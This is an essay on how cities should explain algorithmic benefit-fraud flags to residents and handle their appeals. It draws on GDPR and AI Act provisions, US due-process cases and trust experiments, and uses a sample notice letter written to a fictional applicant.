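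The judge did not order SAS to reveal its formula. If the formula had to stay secret, the remedy was for the district to stop using it to dismiss teachers. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. The judge also rejected a separate claim that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for decisions, so the ruling concerns whether people can check a score more than whether the score is reliable. The ruling does not bind other courts, but a city that wants to cut off benefits based on a vendor's secret score should expect the same argument.

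Joan's position would be weaker than the teachers'. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case brought by New York City residents, the Supreme Court required notice with reasons and a hearing before an agency stops welfare payments. But Joan doesn't receive the benefit yet, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether applicants have the same protection. Benefit statutes often give applicants a hearing after a refusal, but the city has not refused Joan anything, so that right would not help her with a check on her application that only delays the money.

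### When a tool only advises

The GDPR's strongest rights apply to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A city can easily avoid meeting that condition by having a caseworker approve each flag, even if she spends only ten seconds on it.

The CJEU partly closed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. A person who is turned down can then ask the credit agency for an explanation, even though the other organisation made the final decision.

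That reasoning could extend to a benefits office, but there would be dispute over how strongly caseworkers rely on the score and whether extra checks affect someone significantly enough. Caseworkers who order extra checks for 97% of flagged applications and 4% of the rest appear to rely on the score strongly, though careful caseworkers with a good tool might also agree with it most of the time. Records of how long staff spent on each file and what they thought before seeing the score would be better evidence. A request for one document probably doesn't affect someone significantly enough, while a home visit and six weeks without rent money might.

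Joan's right to ask for a copy of the personal data the city holds on her does not depend on who made the decision. The CJEU has treated the credit profile an agency generates about a person as data that person can see, so Joan could probably get her score this way, unless a national law restricts access in fraud cases.

| Rule | If the tool decides alone | If an official decides with its help | Does it apply now? |
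|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Explanation, plus safeguards such as human review | Only if the official relies strongly on the output | Yes |
| GDPR, access to one's own data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Person must be told | Person must be told | From December 2027, or by August 2030 for many existing public systems |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation | Explanation | Since August 2026 on paper, with unclear effect |
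| French administrative code | Notice, without which the decision is void, and details on request | Notice, and details on request | Yes |
| US due process | Reasons and a chance to be heard before losing a protected interest | The same | Yes |

A city can act without waiting for the courts. Joan needs the same information whether or not a caseworker approved the flag, because the approval doesn't help her find out that the city has misread one of her records.

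### A notice that a resident can use

The following letter is an example of what the city could send her.

> Dear Ms. Pruitt,
>
> On May 6 we chose your application for help with the rent for an extra check. We have not refused it, and we are not accusing you of anything. We don't have the staff to check every application, so a computer program compares each one with city and payroll records, gives it a score from 0 to 100, and suggests a check at 60 or more. Yours scored 68. Last year, about half of the applications we checked this way needed no correction. The main reason for your score is a payroll record showing that Lakeside Laundry paid you in April, because you told us that you left that job on February 28. Without this record your score would have been 53, and the program would not have suggested a check. Your three addresses in the past year also raised your score. Daniel Reyes,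 a caseworker, read your application and decided to check it because of the payroll record. Please send us your last pay slip or a letter from the laundry by May 20. If you can't get either, call Mr. Reyes at 555-0142 and he will contact the laundry himself. We will decide on your application by June 3. If a record is wrong or misleading, tell Mr. Reyes. Within five working days he will correct it or add your explanation, and look at your application again. He can also send you a free copy of every record we used. You can appeal against this check until June 5, by phone, by letter or at any city office. Someone who had no part in the decision to check your application will answer within ten working days. If we refuse your application, you can appeal against that separately. The Tenants' Law Center (555-0178) gives free advice and is not part of the city.

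Suppose the April payment was holiday pay that the laundry still owed Joan. Every record is then accurate, but she may be the only person who can explain the payment. This is why the letter invites her to explain records as well as correct them. She can explain this one because the letter names the employer and the month.

The counterfactual shows her where to focus her effort. She could spend an afternoon proving that she really did live at three addresses, but that would not change the outcome. The letter lists correction and appeal separately because a phone call can fix a misread record in days, whereas an appeal might not be decided until the check is over.

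Such a letter reveals one mismatch that the city already knows about, and Joan still has to produce the pay slip. Some officials will nevertheless worry that it shows cheats what to hide.

### A notice that only satisfies the form

Many offices would send something shorter:

> The city has selected your application for further review under the applicable regulations. An algorithmic system supported this selection by processing income, residence and household data to ensure that benefits are provided lawfully. An employee will make the final decision. You may request more information about the processing, or exercise your data protection rights, by writing to the Data Protection Officer. The city's algorithm register contains general information.

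This letter would pass a checklist. It identifies the tool, its purpose, the kinds of data used, the human role and where to write, which is close to what a French notice must contain. But Joan can't tell from it that the problem is a payment from the laundry, because "income data" could just as well mean the figure she wrote on the form. It doesn't specify what document she should send or by when, and she may reasonably think the city has turned her down.

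The letter also directs her to the wrong person, a data protection officer who can arrange a copy of her file, perhaps in a month, but can't decide her application. By the time the copy arrives, the city may have refused her for failing to explain a payment it never mentioned. The lawyer who drafted the letter probably wanted to avoid saying anything that could be wrong, and so wrote one that would fit any applicant.

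Even a good explanation can make people feel better informed than they are. *Information That Matters* (Schmude et al., 2024) examines what people affected by algorithmic decisions want to know. Participants became more confident after receiving explanations, but they had trouble finding information and judging how well they had understood it. People who thought a system was risky mainly asked why it was being used, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked. Joan is probably in the first group, so the sentence about staff shortages may matter more to her than the score.

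A city should test whether readers understand its letters, not whether they feel informed. It could give a letter to a dozen benefit recipients and ask each of them what the city thinks is wrong, what they would send and by when. If three of them believe the city has refused the application, the letter needs rewriting.

### How an appeal should work

The letter is only as good as what happens when Joan calls. A working appeal would go roughly like this:

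1. Joan says in her own words what is wrong. She doesn't have to name a legal ground or understand the model.
2. The city sends her and the reviewer the same file, with the records the tool used, their dates and where they came from.
3. A reviewer who took no part in the decision, and who has not seen the score, decides from the file and from what Joan says whether the check is justified.
4. The reviewer writes down the decision and the reasons, and only then opens the score.
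5. Joan gets an answer by the date in the letter. If the city misses it, the check ends and her application goes forward.
6. The city corrects the record where it came from, and analysts look for other people with the same problem.

The idea of an independent reviewer goes back at least to *Goldberg*, which allowed an official with some earlier involvement in a case to hear it, but not one who had taken part in the decision under review. Also hiding the score at first keeps a score of 68 from making an ordinary explanation about holiday pay sound suspicious, although the reviewer still knows that somebody flagged the application. Seeing the score afterwards lets the reviewer check whether the tool used the right data.

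The deadline doesn't bind the city unless missing it has a consequence. If the check ends automatically at the deadline, the burden of delay falls on the city, which can hire more reviewers, instead of on Joan. Some wrong applications will get through. That seems acceptable for a routine document check, since the city can still look at the case later, but it would be reckless to drop a child-safety investigation because a deadline had passed.

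The last step helps other people the most. If only Joan's file were corrected, the next applicant with late holiday pay would have to contest the same error. If payroll records show when an employer paid someone, and the model treats that as proof that she was still working, the fault is in how analysts prepared the data. Houston's district did the opposite when it left a score alone because recalculating it was difficult, even though a correction that could change many scores matters to many people.

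However, appeals are a poor measure of how many mistakes a tool makes. Suppose it flags 1,000 applications in a year, 60 people appeal and 30 win. The 50% success rate can't be applied to all 1,000 flags, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The 30 successful appeals also leave out any mistakes that nobody appealed. If reviewers check a random 100 of the other 940 applications and find that the city misread a record in 20 of them, about 188 people had a good case but never appealed. Appeals then caught 30 of roughly 218 mistakes, or 14%. A sample of 100 leaves a lot of room for error, but even at the low end of the plausible range, about 125 people with a good case would not have appealed.

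Analysts should be careful about retraining a model on the results of appeals. People who speak the city's main language, or who have a lawyer, may appeal more often. If analysts use their successful appeals to correct the training data and count everyone else's flags as correct, retraining will gradually lower the scores of people like them, while the rest keep their high scores.

### What experiments show about residents' trust

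Officials often hope that explanations and appeals will make residents trust a tool, and the evidence that explanations do so is fairly good. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested two kinds of openness, giving people access to the algorithm and explaining the decision. The scenarios were a refused visa application, where the official has little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where the official has a lot.

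Explaining the decision raised trust more than giving access to the algorithm did. Some of the extra trust extended to the human decision-maker. But the effects differed between the two scenarios, so a city can't assume that a result about visas will hold for benefits. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, records a 2025 replication by Fang and colleagues. The replication again found that explanation raised trust, but access mattered too. Explanations seem to help, but publishing the algorithm may or may not add anything for the person affected.

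The quality of an explanation may matter less than one would hope. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) built a mock version of a system that Dutch police use to give the public recommendations. In their first experiment, 717 people saw no explanation, an account of the procedure, the reasons for the recommendation, or both. Any explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. A second experiment, with 1,005 people, added specific instructions for getting the result the participants wanted. The researchers suggest that people may trust a government more when they see it making an effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains.

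Offering an appeal does less to make people accept AI decisions. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three studies with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In the British study, 1,462 people, about half of them receiving Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, rated whether they would prefer a public servant or an AI program to handle a claim. The scale ran from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). The AI was up to three weeks faster than the usual four weeks, and wrongly rejected up to 20% more claims. Some participants were also told that claimants could appeal to a human.

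Participants believed that the appeal existed, but it had no statistically significant effect on their preferences. The Max Planck Society's press release *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) reports that the information slightly increased trust, but the paper's result is compatible with no effect and makes a large one unlikely. Still, reading a sentence about a hypothetical appeal is a weak test of how a real one would affect people. Someone who has called Mr. Reyes and had her record corrected in three days might well feel differently.

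The same research suggests that people who design such a tool without asking claimants may misjudge what claimants would accept. On average, the British participants would accept a rise of about five percentage points in wrongful rejections for each week saved, and a representative sample of 987 Americans would accept about 2.4 points. But claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, by nearly six points on the scale in both countries. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness, even in Britain, where the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Knowing a claimant or having claimed another benefit did not clearly improve their guesses.

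In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, but both groups gave accuracy similar weight. A council that justifies a benefits model by its faster decisions is therefore giving claimants a reason that matters less to them than to non-claimants.

### Being trusted and deserving trust

If almost any explanation raises trust, the empty letter might reassure Joan about as much as the useful one. That would help the city's reputation but hurt Joan, because she would be less likely to question a mistake. A survey showing that 80% of residents trust a tool doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong.

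A tool deserves trust if it works well enough for its purpose and the city finds and corrects its mistakes. Explanations should help residents judge whether a tool meets both conditions. A city can test its decision letters by giving volunteers invented applications, half of them with an error planted in the records, and a letter explaining each result. If the letters work, volunteers whose records contain the error should trust the result less than the others do, and more of them should contest it. If both groups trust the result equally, the letters are reassuring people without helping them notice errors.

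By this standard, an explanation can succeed even if it lowers trust. Joan learns from her letter that half of the checked applications needed no correction. That will probably not improve her opinion of the program, but it is true, and she can see from it that a flag is weak evidence against her, which may give her the confidence to call.

### Does transparency matter only if people can act on it?

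Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, argue that AI transparency too often consists of technical documents that the public can't understand or use. They call transparency meaningful if it is technically feasible for an organisation, connects to people's lives, and helps make action possible. They build on an older distinction between nominal transparency, in which information is available, and effective transparency, in which its audience can use it. An organisation can also hide information by releasing so much that nobody finds it.

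The two letters to Joan support their view, since the one she can't act on is almost useless to her. But information that one person can't use can still help a large group of people in the same position, or a journalist a year later. An individual Houston teacher could do little about a secret formula, but the union could take the district to court. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe a similar case among people who do piecework on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The platform gave workers no way to share information about the people who hired them. Turkopticon, a separate tool, let them share reports of bad employers and press together for better jobs.

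If the argument is taken too narrowly, an agency that offers no appeal could also use it as an excuse not to give reasons, since nobody could do anything with them. Such an agency should create an appeal. People can also want reasons for their own sake. For example, someone whose home an investigator has searched may want to know why, even if the case is closed and she has nothing left to contest.

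Still, the view is a good guide to how a city should spend its money. Many cities will find it easier to buy software that produces better explanations than to hire people who answer the phone. If Joan's city can afford only the software or a new employee this year, it should hire another person to answer the phone with Mr. Reyes.
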